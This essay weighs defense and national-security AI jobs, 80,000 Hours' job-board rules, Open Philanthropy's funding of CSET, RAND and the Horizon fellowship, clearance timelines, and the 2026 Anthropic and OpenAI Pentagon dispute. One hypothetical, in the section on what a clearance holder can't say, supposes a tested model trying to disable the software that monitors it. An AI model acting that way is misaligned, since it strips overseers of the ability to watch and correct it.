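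The Carnegie Mellon job is the most ambiguous of the four. Finding ways to fool an American model before an enemy does is useful safety work. But the team also works on "counter AI applications", which usually means ways of defeating an opponent's AI, and the engineer would turn research into tools for operational use. An AI-written summary of a senior version of the job on Effective Altruism's job board mentioned adversarial capabilities but not counter AI. An applicant who relied on it could miss the part most likely to worry her. She should ask who sponsors the work and whether they want to protect their own systems or attack someone else's.

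The engineer's replacement would probably be good at the job, because applicants with a bachelor's degree need eight years of experience, and those with a doctorate need two. Many security engineers with that background care about finding flaws, whatever they think about superintelligence. But the board has listed several similar vacancies at the university within a few weeks, so the institute may be short of people, and one more engineer could mean more tools of both kinds.

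At the Future of Life Institute, the next-best candidate would share most of the applicant's concerns, because the institute requires a year of research on existential risks from AI, biology or nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI and National Security Lead, Future of Life Institute* profiles Hamza Chaudhry, who has held the post and led the institute's work with the federal government on subjects including weapons of mass destruction, cyber capabilities and the military's use of AI. His successor would have to be noticeably better than other safety advocates to make much difference, whereas at Fort Belvoir caring about the problem might be enough to set someone apart.

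Palisade's head of policy once worked in national-security contracting and held a clearance, but he wants a colleague with more recent experience inside government. The new expert would have to judge when to use trusted relationships with former colleagues and when to leave them alone. Another applicant couldn't supply the same relationships, which makes this expert harder to replace. The relationships are also easy to damage, for instance if an old friend at the Pentagon starts to feel that the expert is briefing them every time they meet.

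Both advocates could do harm without working on weapons. If they convince an official that AI may soon outwit humans, he might support safety tests, or he might decide that the United States must build it first. Brundage warned about this kind of talk in 2017. The risk is probably lower at organisations that aim to prevent the disaster than at a contractor selling the technology, but an official could still react either way.

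For someone with the technical skills, the testing job looks like the best of the four, because the tester can find faults in systems the military might use. For a former intelligence officer who can't code, Palisade is the obvious choice. It pays $140,000 to $180,000 a year, and both ends of that range are higher than the tester's. The Future of Life Institute offers up to $210,000. An applicant deciding between testing and advocacy may need to be careful not to let salary decide.

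80,000 Hours did not include the Defense Threat Reduction Agency among the Pentagon bodies it named in 2023, so the lists of offices would not have led anyone to the agency's testing job. Searching by type of work is probably more useful than searching by well-known office. The job board's labels are less helpful, because Effective Altruism gave the same "direct high impact" tag to the testing job, the senior engineering job at Carnegie Mellon and the lead role at the Future of Life Institute.

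### How 80,000 Hours chooses jobs for its board

80,000 Hours applies the same criteria to every employer on its job board and has no separate published rule for defense jobs. It lists a job if the role could help someone work on a major global problem or gain career capital. It endorses the roles it lists, not the organisations or their missions, so a testing job at the Pentagon could appear on the board even if 80,000 Hours staff disliked most of what the Pentagon does.

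The charity's main reason for excluding a job is direct harm. It advises people almost never to take a job that itself does serious harm, even if they hope more good will come of it. It will consider harmless roles at an organisation that does harm overall, for example if the employee could improve the organisation or learn something valuable, but the job should be significantly better than the person's other options. The charity is more cautious about these roles because the workplace could change the person's values and taking the job could signal support for harmful work. The concern about signalling support is close to what critics call legitimation, so the charity does consider that danger when it recommends jobs, even though it has no special rule for the military.

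The rule about direct harm is hard to apply to weapons. An engineer who improves a targeting system may help kill people, but someone like Flournoy could argue that a stronger military prevents a war. The charity doesn't say whether it would count the engineer's work as directly harmful, or how it would treat the CDAO architect, who builds the platform where other people run their tools.

Staff normally spend less than a minute checking the details of a vacancy if the organisation and type of role are familiar. They take longer over unfamiliar ones and sometimes consult experts. A minute may be enough for a research post at a think tank, but it isn't enough to find out who will use an engineer's tools or whether a tester's superiors listen to her. Applicants should treat a listing as a suggestion to investigate, which is roughly how the charity describes it.

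80,000 Hours also calls a job's absence from its board a neutral signal, and acknowledges that the board may underrepresent large organisations with too many vacancies to review. The Pentagon's size may partly explain why the charity has recommended few jobs there, alongside its worry about harm.

Some people in the effective altruism community want a stricter standard. Nick (2026), in *OpenAI from Non-profit to deal with the U.S. Department of War*, asked 80,000 Hours to remove every OpenAI job after the company agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. One reply to the post called working at OpenAI "close to indefensible". Both objected to the whole employer, whereas 80,000 Hours judges each role separately.

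If a contract with the Pentagon were enough to disqualify OpenAI, the same reasoning would seem to disqualify the Pentagon itself, including its testers. A critic could avoid that conclusion by arguing that OpenAI's work on ever more capable models does additional harm. But a rule against anyone who works with the military would exclude the people who find the military's faults along with those who cause them. Judging each role separately makes more sense, provided that someone examines the defense roles carefully.

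### If the applicant isn't a US citizen

Most of these jobs are closed to foreigners. The Fort Belvoir post is for US citizens, and the Carnegie Mellon engineer must get a security clearance, which generally requires citizenship too. Nonprofits are more open, but the Future of Life Institute can't sponsor a visa for its policy lead, so a foreigner would already need the right to work in the country. Palisade accepts an academic background in national security in place of government service, which might suit a foreign researcher with a work permit. Many think tanks also hire non-citizens, and some congressional offices can employ people with green cards, although 80,000 Hours says those jobs are even harder for them to get. Someone who expects to become a citizen could use a think-tank job to prepare for government. For others, 80,000 Hours's 2023 suggestions included academic research, the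 British civil service and becoming a specialist in AI and China. A British citizen worried about military AI may well have more influence in London, where she can apply for government jobs, than working outside government in Washington.

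## What funders paid for and what came of it

A foundation that worries about AI can fund people and institutions outside the defense and intelligence agencies, or it can pay for people to work inside them. Open Philanthropy has done both. A university researcher can criticise a weapons programme in public, but officials are free to ignore her. If the foundation pays for her to work in the programme's own office, officials will at least hear her objections, but she will also have to help with whatever her boss wants done.

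### A think tank at Georgetown

Open Philanthropy began by funding a think tank outside the agencies. In January 2019 it recommended a grant of $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which would advise the government on technology and security, beginning with AI. It explained its reasons in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*.

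Open Philanthropy expected officials to face more and more decisions about AI but couldn't predict which ones, so it paid for good advice in general instead of promoting a particular policy. It also agreed with Richard Danzig, who had argued in *Technology Roulette* that national-security officials concentrate too much on technological superiority, which isn't the same as security. Superior weapons can still have accidents. They can also produce what Danzig called emergent effects, which come from a whole system rather than any one part. For instance, two countries might each build fast AI weapons to deter the other, then each feel that it had to strike first or lose them. Open Philanthropy thought that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make such risks much worse.

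That is a more specific reason to get close to the defense world than 80,000 Hours gave in the same month, when its announcement about US AI policy didn't mention defense. But the lesson about accidents doesn't necessarily make people want to slow down. By 2025, Danzig was urging the Pentagon to move faster on AI.

Much of the case for the grant rested on CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA. Open Philanthropy asked leaders in defense, intelligence and policy about him in confidence and concluded that they found him credible. He had also worked in global health for years, and the funder believed he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. Few people had both backgrounds. His founding team included a former CIA analyst of Chinese technology, a former Pentagon cyber planner and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy.

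Toner discussed the new centre on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2019. According to the episode's summary, she explained why talk of an AI arms race was premature and why immigration was the main policy area that AI advances should affect at that point. So at least one of the centre's leaders was publicly sceptical of the race that critics now accuse the AI safety community of encouraging.

Open Philanthropy listed several reservations, including that CSET's advice might come too early to be useful because people understood the risks of advanced AI so poorly. It also thought that attention to AI and security might lead to premature regulation, which could be harmful. It didn't list the danger that CSET's work would intensify competition, even though one of the centre's main tasks was to track technology in countries that interested US policymakers. A Pentagon official could easily use a careful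 report on Chinese progress to request more money to stay ahead.

Open Philanthropy's last big reservation was that Matheny might leave, in which case it said it would have to reconsider its support. In January 2021 it recommended another $8 million, which Good Ventures described as meant particularly for work on security and AI. Matheny went to the White House in March. In August Open Philanthropy recommended $38.9 million more over three years, evidently having decided that the centre could do well without him.

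These three grants total about $102 million. CSET put the last one at $42 million, and neither side explains the discrepancy. Other donors have given much less. The largest of them may be the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity. Its grant record, *Georgetown University*, lists $3 million in 2022 for the centre's work on AI and cybersecurity.

### Backing one person

Matheny worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House until June 2022 and then became chief executive of RAND. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million that April for work on the risks of advanced AI and $10 million that May for biosecurity. Matheny could spend both sums as he thought best. In 2024 Open Philanthropy gave another $2.5 million for him to direct, which he divided between a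 training programme in technology policy and a research fund. Open Philanthropy also lists a $2.5 million gift to RAND in 2025.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million | Launching the centre |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million | General support |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.9 million | General support |
| January 2022 | Technology Policy Fellowship | $2.9 million | The 2022 fellows |
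| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Research on AI risks |
| May 2023 | RAND | $10 million | Biosecurity research |
| 2024 | RAND | $2.5 million | Training and research |
| 2025 | RAND | $2.5 million | Emerging technology |

The total is about $125 million, and CSET received roughly four-fifths of it. The table leaves out most of what the fellowship received after 2022, along with grants to other think tanks that advise the Pentagon, such as the Center for a New American Security.

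Officials had told 80,000 Hours that an ambitious young person should choose a job for the rising boss rather than the office. Open Philanthropy seems to have given money in much the same way, by choosing a person to trust with it. Discretionary gifts let a well-informed person act quickly, without writing a proposal for each project. They also depend heavily on that person's judgement, and outsiders have little chance to object before he spends the money.

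### Fellows inside the government

The fellowship grew out of a hiring problem at CSET. Remco Zwetsloot, who studied the AI workforce and recruited staff there, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that he kept meeting people who knew the technology well but had no policy experience. Hiring them was risky, and teaching a policy person the basics of AI was often easier. He wanted to send the technologists somewhere to learn how government worked, but few suitable programmes existed.

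Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy incubated the project as its own Technology Policy Fellowship. It recommended $2,869,940 in January 2022 to support that year's fellows. As planned from the start, the fellowship later became independent, as the main programme of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Zwetsloot led. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year of independence. Open Philanthropy also made two grants of about $240,000 each to Georgetown for a fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy.

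A Horizon fellow first trains part-time for about ten weeks, learning who makes policy and how to write a memo. Horizon then introduces her to possible hosts and helps her practice for interviews. If a Senate office or a federal agency wants her, she works there full-time for a year or two. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law, lets a nonprofit pay her salary. Her host supervises her and decides what she works on, so Horizon has much more influence over who becomes a fellow than over what fellows do afterwards.

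Horizon has never been large by Washington standards. Politico counted more than a dozen funded AI fellows in October 2023. By the summer of 2026, there were more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Horizon's recruiting text on Binghamton University's site. Horizon has placed fellows at DARPA and the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and some alumni have taken jobs at the Department of Defense. There seems to be no public count of fellows who went to defense or intelligence offices. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* comes closest. It counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and says that others went to the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the White House.

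Junior fellows in the 2027 fellowship, who typically have less than three years of experience and no doctorate, can go only to think tanks, so a new graduate can't use it to get into the Pentagon. Other fellows can apply for the executive branch and earn $130,000, or at least $190,000 if they are senior.

### A faster route in 2026

In mid-2026 the White House issued an executive order on AI security and a companion memorandum on AI in the national-security agencies. The Horizon Institute for Public Service then published *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, which describes the offices involved and announces an AI Rapid Response Fellowship. The new fellowship aimed to put experienced people into federal offices as soon as possible, while people who applied for Horizon's ordinary fellowship that summer would start work about a year later. Horizon thought the following six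 months might be among the most important times to join.

According to Ogar's *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (2026), applicants had to be US citizens, and Horizon preferred people with a current or past security clearance. The main track was for people with roughly two to six or more years of relevant work. Horizon hasn't published the size of the cohort.

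Pay for rapid response fellows started at $170,000, or $250,000 for senior fellows. In 2023 Zwetsloot had warned against paying so much that a fellowship attracts people who wouldn't stay on a government salary. Even $170,000 is more than the top salary for the AI testing job at Fort Belvoir, so a fellow who wanted to stay in government might have to take a pay cut. That matters more if the funder expects to produce senior officials than if the aim is to help with an emergency for a year.

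These fellows would also be closer to military decisions than a researcher at Georgetown. The memorandum directs the Department of Defense to review its rules on autonomy in weapons and to change its purchasing so it can adopt frontier models faster. A fellow working on the weapons rules might tighten the conditions for using a weapon. A fellow working on purchasing might get a model into use before anyone had tested it properly, or might write good tests into the new process. Horizon can favor one placement over the other when it makes introductions, but the fellow and the host make the final choice.

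The order also authorized the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based partly on a secret test of their cyber capabilities. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations. A fellow who agreed might still do useful work at the NSA, but a good evaluation there could make it harder to argue for moving the work to a civilian agency.

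One advantage of funding people is that they can move when responsibilities shift between agencies. Horizon Institute for Public Service pointed out that the Treasury had very little to do with AI policy six months before the order gave it a leading role. A funder that had spent years building up one office at the Commerce Department could have had its experts in the wrong department.

The government may eventually need less of this help. The same memorandum calls for the federal personnel office to create a reserve of vetted outside AI experts that national-security agencies can draw on. Zwetsloot has said he would like agencies to have enough experts of their own that fellowships like his become unnecessary.

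### What a grantmaker told individuals

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, published a list of useful jobs for people worried about AI. He included jobs in government and the think tanks that advise it, which he thought would suit generalists but probably take a long time to have an impact. He did not single out defense. He also suggested starting on another technology issue in government and moving to AI later, because he expected official interest in AI to grow.

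Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, referred interested readers to the funder's own fellowships and named CSET as a place that had done good work on understanding AI in other countries. His career advice thus favored the same paths as the funder's grants. It isn't improper for a grantmaker to recommend what it funds, but a reader who takes both the grants and the advice as signs that a path is promising may be counting one opinion twice.

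Within government, Karnofsky seemed keenest on the work on other countries. He thought good information about their AI projects, which an intelligence analyst could supply, could be crucial in deciding whether to proceed cautiously, race ahead or try to enforce safety standards everywhere. But he also worried that people get too excited about helping the good side win and think too little about disasters that would hurt everyone. He also expected them to be overconfident about which countries were the good ones. An analyst whose office exists to help one side win would need to keep that in mind.

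He warned that in most of the jobs on his list, people can't simply take instructions and apply a narrow skill. He said they should form their own views of the risks or work for leaders they trust. This advice is hard to follow for a junior analyst at the Pentagon, who has to take a lot of instructions and can't count on keeping the same leaders.

Karnofsky rated information security especially highly, because a hostile state could steal a powerful model and use it carelessly. He found it plausible that one more good person in security would help as much as one more in alignment research. He was mainly thinking of AI companies, but several of the 2026 vacancies in national security require the same skills.

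### Counting placements

Organisations that help people find jobs tend to report placements. 80,000 Hours attributed roughly 181 placements to its job board after surveying 91 organisations. Horizon says that over 90% of its alumni went on to full-time work in policy and government, and that almost all its fellows find a host. These are good results for a recruiter, but they don't measure what changed because of the hiring, which is what a funder wants to know.

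Suppose a programme spends $3 million on 15 fellows, and 90% of them stay in policy afterwards. It appears to have produced 13.5 policy careers at a cost of about $222,000 each. But the programme chose people who already wanted to work in government, and 60% of the fellows might have had policy careers without it. If so, it added only 4.5 careers, at about $667,000 each. These numbers are invented, and the 60% could be far too high or too low. Horizon could get a better estimate by checking how many of the applicants it nearly accepted entered government anyway.

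For its undated profile of Horizon, Founders Pledge, another funder, interviewed several current and former fellows and some people who work in policy. All the fellows said that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, which suggests that the true figure for the group was below 60%. But Horizon had paid these fellows' salaries, and Founders Pledge doesn't say how it chose them. Founders Pledge recommended Horizon to donors, but concluded that it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

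Even a perfect estimate of extra careers would not show whether policy improved. When the Chronicle of Philanthropy asked Zwetsloot for highlights of the first year, he mentioned a fellow who helped run a federal programme of free COVID tests and masks. The work was probably valuable but had nothing to do with AI. He expected most of the benefits to be "nebulous and long-term", such as having more people around who can answer policymakers' questions.

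Some fellows worked on policies that matter to the AI safety community. One supported export controls while at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Senator Jim Banks had a Horizon fellow in his office when he introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Banks's office didn't reply when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

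Better evidence comes from two people whom Open Philanthropy had supported at CSET. Ben Buchanan, whom 80,000 Hours cites on AI races, led the centre's work on AI and cybersecurity. Matheny brought him into the Biden White House in 2021. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Buchanan helped restrict exports of advanced chips to China, and the news site Semafor called him one of the policy's key architects.

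Matheny told an internal RAND meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and an important forthcoming executive action. In a hostile letter, the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) said RAND had an "outsized role" in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI. A RAND spokesperson said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

So people whom the funder backed did affect American policy, which placement counts can't show. It is unclear whether they reduced the risk of a catastrophe. Export controls might slow a reckless rival and give safety research more time, but they might also intensify the race with China. Many national-security hawks wanted the controls for their own reasons, so the government might have adopted similar ones without Buchanan. Some of the gains also didn't last. President Trump revoked the executive order in January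 2025, and his administration withdrew a Biden-era rule on chip exports.

These successes happened at the White House and RAND, so they are weak evidence of what a funded fellow can achieve inside the Pentagon. They also involved people who were already senior or well known in their field. On this evidence alone, a funder would probably do better to help a few such people move into government than to place many beginners.

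### Who pays the people who write policy?

Politico's 2023 report made Horizon briefly famous. It described a network funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, with fellows at the Department of Defense and in the offices of senators leading work on AI legislation. One fellow had come to Congress straight from OpenAI. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in a Fortune newsletter that Politico had revealed an organisation "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

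Some critics objected to the fellows' supposed priorities. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to human extinction would distract Congress from the bias, misinformation and loss of privacy that AI was already causing. She also thought that requiring a licence to build advanced AI, which some people in the network supported, would protect the few companies able to meet the conditions.

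Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship didn't pursue policy goals, steer fellows to particular congressional offices or select applicants for their belief in long-term risks. He told the Chronicle that fellows had also worked on checking AI tools for unfairness, which is close to what Raji wanted. But Politico found an Open Philanthropy document, updated in August 2022 when the funder still housed the programme, which said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. According to the same document, the fellowship welcomed ideological diversity and didn't require any particular worldview. The founders seem to have hoped to attract people with these concerns but been willing to take others.

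Another objection came from Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who said that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who handled the original CSET grant and recommended the 2024 gift to RAND, was on Anthropic's board at the time of Politico's report. Matheny had just become a trustee of a body that helps oversee the company.

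Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said that profit didn't motivate its funders or grantees. He noted that the 2017 grant bought no shares, and that rules aimed at the most advanced models would cost large companies more than small ones. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had opposed licensing. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy, and in 2025 he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. This is a decent answer to the charge of personal enrichment, but it doesn't remove the conflict entirely, because a charity can also benefit when its shares go up.

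Stretton's rule would hurt military testing. A foundation that cares about AI accidents has a policy interest in how the Pentagon tests AI, so the rule would bar its fellows from the work they might do best. If a foundation doesn't pay a tester's salary, a company that sells the system often will. Disclosure and close supervision by permanent staff would deal with most of the problem the rule is meant to solve, with less harm to testing.

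The critics' strongest case is about disclosure. David Skaggs, a former congressman and former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full openness about where the fellows came from. Horizon names donors and refuses money from people who want to influence specific policies. But Grantable lists roughly $30 million in donations for 2022 to 2024, and about $17 million of that came through three large donor-advised funds, which pass on money for clients who can remain anonymous. An official who hosts a Horizon fellow may therefore be unable to find out who paid for more than half of the programme.

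RAND had a separate problem with openness. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed members of a philanthropic network a proposal for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the document wasn't final and said its rules stop funders from influencing its conclusions. Both statements may be true, but his request made an ordinary policy proposal look secretive.

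The criticism later became more partisan. In 2024 the Republican senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that AI fellows might be shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders. Buchanan came under similar suspicion, although Georgetown's payments to him differed from Horizon's in that the federal government reimbursed the university each month. He told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

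Horizon's main defence is that hosts decide what fellows do, which makes the fellowship more respectable but also limits what a donor can expect from it. If a fellow at the Pentagon works entirely on her host's priorities, she reduces the risk of catastrophe only when she does the work better than someone else would, or notices a danger the office would have missed. If she also pushes her funder's views, Stretton and Cruz have a point. Most fellows probably fall somewhere in between, since anyone who knows a subject well has opinions about it and people will ask for them.

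A fellow's funding may be used against her even if she never mentions it. Suppose she tells a colonel that a targeting tool failed its tests, and the contractor's lobbyist replies that a billionaire with AI investments paid her salary. The test results are no less valid, but the colonel now has an excuse to ignore them. She would be better protected if she had told the office about her funding on her first day and a permanent employee had repeated the tests.

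## Getting in, and deciding whether to stay

Only the government can grant a security clearance, even when a funder pays the fellow's salary. The government's checks may take longer than the time some people in AI safety think is left before the most important decisions.

### Citizenship, background checks and Washington

Only US citizens can get a clearance, so a foreigner would have to naturalise first. 80,000 Hours wrote in its 2023 article that citizens can find it harder to get one if they have used recreational drugs in the previous five years, hold dual citizenship, or have many close friends who are foreign citizens, especially of countries hostile to the United States.

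Foreign friendships may be a particular problem for people in AI safety, because the field is so international. For example, an American engineer who shared a house with a Chinese doctoral student during two years at a research institute in Oxford may well get a clearance, but investigators will want to know about the housemate. The Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office (DHS I&A) warns that checks on foreign contacts, relatives or finances can cause delays. 80,000 Hours advises people to keep records of their foreign travel and addresses for the past ten years, with the name of someone who can confirm each address.

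Agencies can add stricter rules. According to ClearanceJobs (2024), the National Security Agency (NSA) tells applicants on its forms that it will reject anyone who has used marijuana or another illegal drug in the past twelve months. A moderator on the site's forum said that applicants can't appeal such rules. Someone who smoked marijuana last summer in California, where state law allows it, would do better to wait before applying than to lie about it. The University of Kansas's *Intelligence Community Tips for the Hiring & Security Clearance Process* recommends honesty above all, because time and other factors can make up for many problems. The Washington Center, which arranges internships in the capital, gives similar advice about debts and suggests showing investigators a repayment plan. RAND's reference sheet on vetting also covers misperceptions about mental health treatment and police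 records.

An applicant to a federal agency may wait months for a reply before the background check begins, though a fellowship can shorten that wait. Most of the jobs are in or near Washington, and the rest are mainly in agencies' regional hubs. The pay is well below what companies offer, and 80,000 Hours says people who want to rise quickly often work up to 80 hours a week.

The wait for a clearance depends partly on its level. The Washington Center gives averages of three to six months for a Secret clearance and six to 12 for Top Secret. It gives 12 to 18 months or more for Top Secret jobs that involve specially protected intelligence and a polygraph test. DHS I&A reports an average of three to four months but says some cases take a year. The Kansas advice gives an average of nine to 15 months between a conditional offer from an intelligence agency and the first day at work. It also warns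 that already having a clearance may not shorten the wait.

### A master's degree begun in 2027

Suppose a student starts a two-year master's degree in September 2027, finishes in June 2029 and then applies to an intelligence agency. If she gets a conditional offer after five months, which is a guess, and starts work nine to 15 months after that, which is the Kansas figure, she will start between August 2030 and February 2031. The table compares this with two quicker plans, using the Kansas figure for each.

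| Plan | Conditional offer | First day at work |
|---|---|---|
| Master's degree, then apply | November 2029 | August 2030 to February 2031 |
| Master's degree, applying in the final year | January 2029 | October 2029 to April 2030 |
| No master's degree, applying in January 2027 | June 2027 | March to September 2028 |

In Rodriguez's fast forecast, published on November 30, 2026, a point of no return could come within 12 to 18 months, between late November 2027 and late May 2028. The student would still be in her first year then. Someone who skipped the degree would have been in the job for three months at most, and would probably have spent them learning how the office worked.

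*Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), written in July by the manager of 80,000 Hours' job board, gives a slower forecast from the same year, with transformative AI quite plausible within five years and quite likely by 2040. Even on the slowest plan, the student will have about nine years in government first if it arrives in 2040, and between five and 11 months if it arrives in July 2031. Both forecasts come from the same charity, and someone who expects AI to develop more slowly than either has less reason to hurry.

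The forecasts are also about different events. Rodriguez described AI that nobody could control or switch off, while the manager meant AI that transforms society. The decisions that matter to an official could come before either event. In a footnote to its 2025 guide, 80,000 Hours guessed that the most pivotal moments for policy would come when somebody first deployed systems powerful enough to lock in certain futures.

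Whether the degree is worth the delay depends on how much more influence it would give her. Suppose she sees a 20% chance that the key decisions will come before she could start on any plan, a 30% chance that they will come during the extra time the degree takes, and a 50% chance that they will come later. She would then have an 80% chance of being in government for those decisions without the degree and a 50% chance with it. The degree would have to increase her influence by 60% to make up for the delay, since 50% × 1.6 = 80%. If she changed her estimates to 5%, 10% and 85%, an increase of about 12% would be enough. These probabilities are invented, but an applicant could do the same calculation with her own.

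For people who expect the key decisions within three to five years, 80,000 Hours prefers short master's degrees, fellowships and jobs in Congress to a PhD, which can take six years or more. But in November 2025 it thought that building some career capital was usually still worthwhile, except for people who were very confident that artificial general intelligence was fairly likely by 2027. It thinks people more often overestimate than underestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy.

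A year later, Rodriguez was telling listeners to switch to AI safety at once if they had been building career capital. If her timetable is right, hardly anyone without a security clearance could follow that advice by joining an intelligence agency in time. People without a clearance would do better to look for work that doesn't require one.

### What a clearance holder can't say

People sign an agreement to protect classified information before they see any, and it still binds them after they leave the government. Former intelligence staff usually also have to let their old agency review anything they write about their work before they publish it. A logistics planner might find this a nuisance, but it matters much more to someone who took the job to warn people about AI.

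Suppose a tester at an intelligence agency finds that a model tries to disable the software that monitors it. She can tell her boss, the agency's inspector general, or staff on the congressional intelligence committees who have the right clearances. She can't tell a journalist or ask a friend at a university whether she has misread the result. If she later publishes something about models that evade monitoring, she will have to rely on published research, and her readers won't know that she has seen something worse.

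A former official can still criticise the policy, because classification covers information and not opinions. But she is easy to dismiss if she can't share her evidence, particularly if her old colleagues hint that the secret evidence supports them. Some companies are stricter about criticism. According to Wiblin, on the 80,000 Hours blog in November 2026, Google DeepMind gets staff to sign contracts that bar them for life from criticising anything Google does.

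Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice abuse. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak (2026) points out that the public might never have heard about the NSA's overreach without Edward Snowden. Snowden, a contractor who gave classified files to journalists in 2013, has lived in Russia since and faces criminal charges in the United States. An applicant shouldn't take a job assuming she could go to the press as he did if necessary.

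An engineer who mainly wants to fix faulty systems may not mind the secrecy much. Someone whose main talent is persuading the public gives up far more, and would probably do better at a think tank or an advocacy group.

### Working on policies she opposes

A civil servant normally keeps her job when the president changes, but the new president may reverse the policy she works on. She might join the government to write rules on AI testing under one administration and have to dismantle them under the next. 80,000 Hours warns people considering White House jobs that all staff there have to advance the administration's policies, whatever their own views. It also notes that some analysts think the Trump administration has brought political vetting into the hiring of career civil servants, who are supposed to be nonpartisan.

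She may have to deal with this alone, because few of her colleagues are likely to have taken the job out of concern about AI. Workers at an AI company can find one another more easily. A commenter on Barak's post mentioned a petition, Not Divided, that almost 1,000 Google employees and almost 100 OpenAI employees had signed. An NSA analyst who thinks her office is reckless may not know anyone who shares her worry and has the clearance to hear the details. Without such a person, she will find it hard to tell whether she has spotted a real danger or misunderstood a routine practice.

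Neither the 2023 article nor the 2025 guide from 80,000 Hours advises readers on which limits to set before they start a job, how to object through official channels or when to resign. 80,000 Hours has advised people to save enough money to be able to leave, but that advice was for people at AI companies.

An applicant should set her limits before she starts the job, because friendships at work and a sense of mission may make it harder to do so later. The limits will be more useful if she can easily tell when someone has crossed them. For example, "I'll ask for a transfer if we field a targeting tool that failed its tests" is harder to reinterpret than "I'll leave if the work becomes unethical."

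Official channels for raising concerns are most useful when somebody has broken the rules, because inspectors general mainly look into illegality, waste and abuse of authority. If an employee's office does something lawful that she considers reckless, she can argue with her superiors, but they may disagree. Many of the hardest cases are probably of this kind, since a government can often change its rules to permit what it wants to do.

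### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to agree to unconditional military use of its models, objecting to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of its products in military work. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's refusal, according to AFP's *OpenAI robotics manager resigns over Pentagon deal* (2026). The agreement allowed the Pentagon to run OpenAI's models on a classified network.

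Nexstar Media (2026) reported that some civilian agencies had already stopped using Anthropic's model Claude after Trump's order. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the designation applied only to its Defense Department customers. Microsoft, Google and Amazon said they would keep offering Anthropic's tools for work that didn't involve the Pentagon, so the company kept important routes to its commercial customers.

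After critics complained that OpenAI had given military officials too much power, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would modify the contract to rule out "domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals". On March 7 a robotics manager at the company announced that she had resigned over the deal.

Anthropic's refusal drew attention to the Pentagon's terms, although the Pentagon still got a frontier model. Barak noted that Anthropic's earlier defense contract had attracted relatively little attention. Public criticism probably helped persuade Altman to change OpenAI's contract, and there might have been much less of it if Anthropic had quietly agreed to the terms.

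### Should 80,000 Hours list OpenAI jobs?

The day after news of the deal broke, Nick demanded that 80,000 Hours remove every OpenAI job from its board and amend any of its articles that recommended working there. The community had already debated this in July 2024, when Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, accused the company of being manipulative and reckless and of failing to prioritise existential safety work. Raemon thought the charity shouldn't advertise Anthropic's jobs either, but considered that case less clear.

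80,000 Hours did answer in 2024, through the manager of its job board, who agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said the board now listed only the company's information security jobs and those directly about safety. The manager argued that even a reckless OpenAI would want to stop rivals from stealing its models, and that the world would be better off if it succeeded. The board would be less inclined to list a team's jobs if the team published no relevant safety research for about a year or changed its stated goal to put less emphasis on safety.

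Critics replied that many readers would take a listing as an endorsement despite any disclaimer. One also doubted that the listings were useful, because anyone capable of doing good safety work at OpenAI would already have heard of the company. 80,000 Hours rewrote its disclaimers but kept the listings.

The charity doesn't seem to have answered the 2026 demand in public. In its July announcement about the job board, it explained why it would stop listing senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, but didn't mention OpenAI. Effective Altruism's separate opportunities board, which gets some of its listings from 80,000 Hours, has advertised a job in Washington leading OpenAI's work with the government on national-security cyber evaluations. It isn't clear where that listing came from.

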